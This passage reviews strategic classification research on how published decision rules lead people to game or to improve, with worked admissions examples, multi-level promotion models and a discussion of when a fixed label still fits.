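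Their second model uses a weighted sum of features, some of which reflect real improvement while others can only be gamed. Suppose applicants are qualified if their coursework and exam marks add up to at least 10. Each extra coursework mark costs 1 and requires learning, while each extra exam mark costs 0.5 through coaching, which teaches nothing. If the school publishes the true rule, applicants choose coaching. The school can correct for this by raising the threshold to 14, since nobody will pay for 4 or more extra exam marks. It then classifies applicants correctly, except in ties, but they still don't learn anything.

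The school could instead count coursework three times as much as the exam, which makes coursework the easier way to raise the total. If it requires a weighted total of 22, an applicant with 5 in coursework and 4 in the exam earns one more coursework mark and becomes qualified. The bar of 14 would have rejected her. But an applicant with 5 and 2 also gets in by raising her coursework to about 6.7, and she is still unqualified. Whether new weights help depends on where applicants start. Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that determines whether there is a linear rule that classifies everyone correctly and under which everyone who can become qualified does.

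In this linear model, everyone who responds to a given rule can change the same feature, because it takes the least effort for all of them. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies people whose choice between manipulating, improving and doing nothing depends on their distance from the acceptance threshold. Some choose a low-effort manipulation that might fail over an improvement that takes more effort but is certain to get them accepted. When improvement takes moderate effort, people far from the threshold find it too demanding.

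### Improvement without a list of causes

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that a person who acquires new features has the same chance of being qualified as people who had those features from the start. It also assumes that this chance depends on a weighted sum of the features and never falls as the sum rises. The designer does not have to specify which features cause a person to be qualified.

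Suppose an applicant's chance of being qualified is 0 up to a score of 4, rises steadily to 100 per cent at 6, and stays there. An applicant who raises her score from 4 to 5 by studying increases her chance of being qualified from 0 to 50 per cent.

| Published bar | Accuracy after people respond | Share of applicants qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (best if nobody responds) | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| 6 (best if people improve) | 100% | 60% |
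| 7 (best if people only game) | 97.5% | 52.5% |

For a single score, the paper proves that the best bar under improvement always lies between the other two or equals one of them. It also shows that a designer who cannot find this bar gets closer with the rule designed for gaming than with the ordinary rule. The figures are consistent with this on accuracy, but the bar of 7 leaves fewer applicants qualified than the bar of 5.

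A designer who knows how the chance of being qualified depends on the features can learn a good linear rule from a sample whose size grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. If she has to estimate this relationship, any errors in the estimate also make her rule worse.

The larger risk is that the relationship changes when people respond. In the example with 200 families, the paper's assumption implies that if every family bought books, 160 of the 200 children would do well. If the new books stay unread, the number remains 120. The paper defends the assumption for features that represent skills or substantive credentials, but Miller and colleagues would point out that deciding which features qualify is a causal judgement.

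### Promotion and relegation

The models so far involve a single decision. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies a person who takes tests repeatedly and moves up or down between levels. Higher levels have harder tests and larger rewards. She can raise her test result by improving, at a cost of c⁺ per unit, or by gaming, at a lower cost, c⁻. Both raise the result equally, so in a single test she would always game.

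Improvement can be worthwhile over time because part of it lasts. Suppose she keeps a share γ of her skill from one period to the next, and values a reward in the next period at β times the same reward now. A unit of improvement today saves her γ units of effort next period, which is worth βγc⁺ today. The effective cost of improvement is therefore (1 − βγ)c⁺. If that cost is more than c⁻, she will never improve, whatever the tests require.

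For example, suppose improvement costs 1, gaming costs 0.5, and β is 0.9. If she keeps 80 per cent of her skill, improvement effectively costs 0.28, so she may choose to improve under a suitable ladder. If she keeps only 40 per cent, it effectively costs 0.64, and no ladder will lead her to improve.

The bar between two levels can be too low or too high to make people improve. The model includes a "leg-up", the extra skill a person gains from being at a higher level, for example from the attention a teacher gives to a pupil who did well on an earlier exam. If the bar is so low that the leg-up more than replaces the skill she loses, then under certain conditions on costs and rewards she games for at least part of the distance and relies on the leg-up later. If the bar is very high, keeping her skill at that level costs too much, so she games or gives up. For a range of bars in between, people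 close enough to the bar improve.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a designer can arrange the levels so that a person climbs as high as the designer wants without ever gaming. The designer has to know the person's costs, patience and rate of forgetting. The proof also assumes that she plans far ahead and knows the bar for each level.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) models tests that may pass a person, fail her or reach no decision, with some probability of each. It compares someone who never games the tests with someone who never improves, when both choose what is best for the current test. If the bars rise in small enough steps, the person who never games can do better in the long run. With other bars, gaming is the better policy, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

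In the model both papers use, improvement and gaming raise the same single result. A single decision therefore cannot encourage improvement when gaming takes less effort, unless the designer adds something like a subsidy. Both papers describe this limit, but it does not hold in general, since the teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example gets students to study by grading two pieces of work.

### Where the original model still fits

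A fixed label is reasonable in applications where nobody expects people to improve. A spammer who adds innocent words to an advertisement is still sending spam, so a filter should judge the message by what it was before he disguised it. A fixed label is also reasonable when the designer wants to know about a past event, such as whether an applicant has ever defaulted on a loan.

A designer who does not know whether people will game or improve can defend the fixed label as a cautious assumption. A bar of 7 is fully accurate whether applicants study or cheat, but a bar of 5 is fully accurate only if they study. However, if they would have studied, a fifth of all applicants miss the chance to become qualified when the bar is 7.

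Even with spam, the correct label can change when the message does. Removing a link to malware makes a message much less dangerous to its recipient, but Hardt and colleagues' measure of accuracy still counts letting the message through as a mistake.
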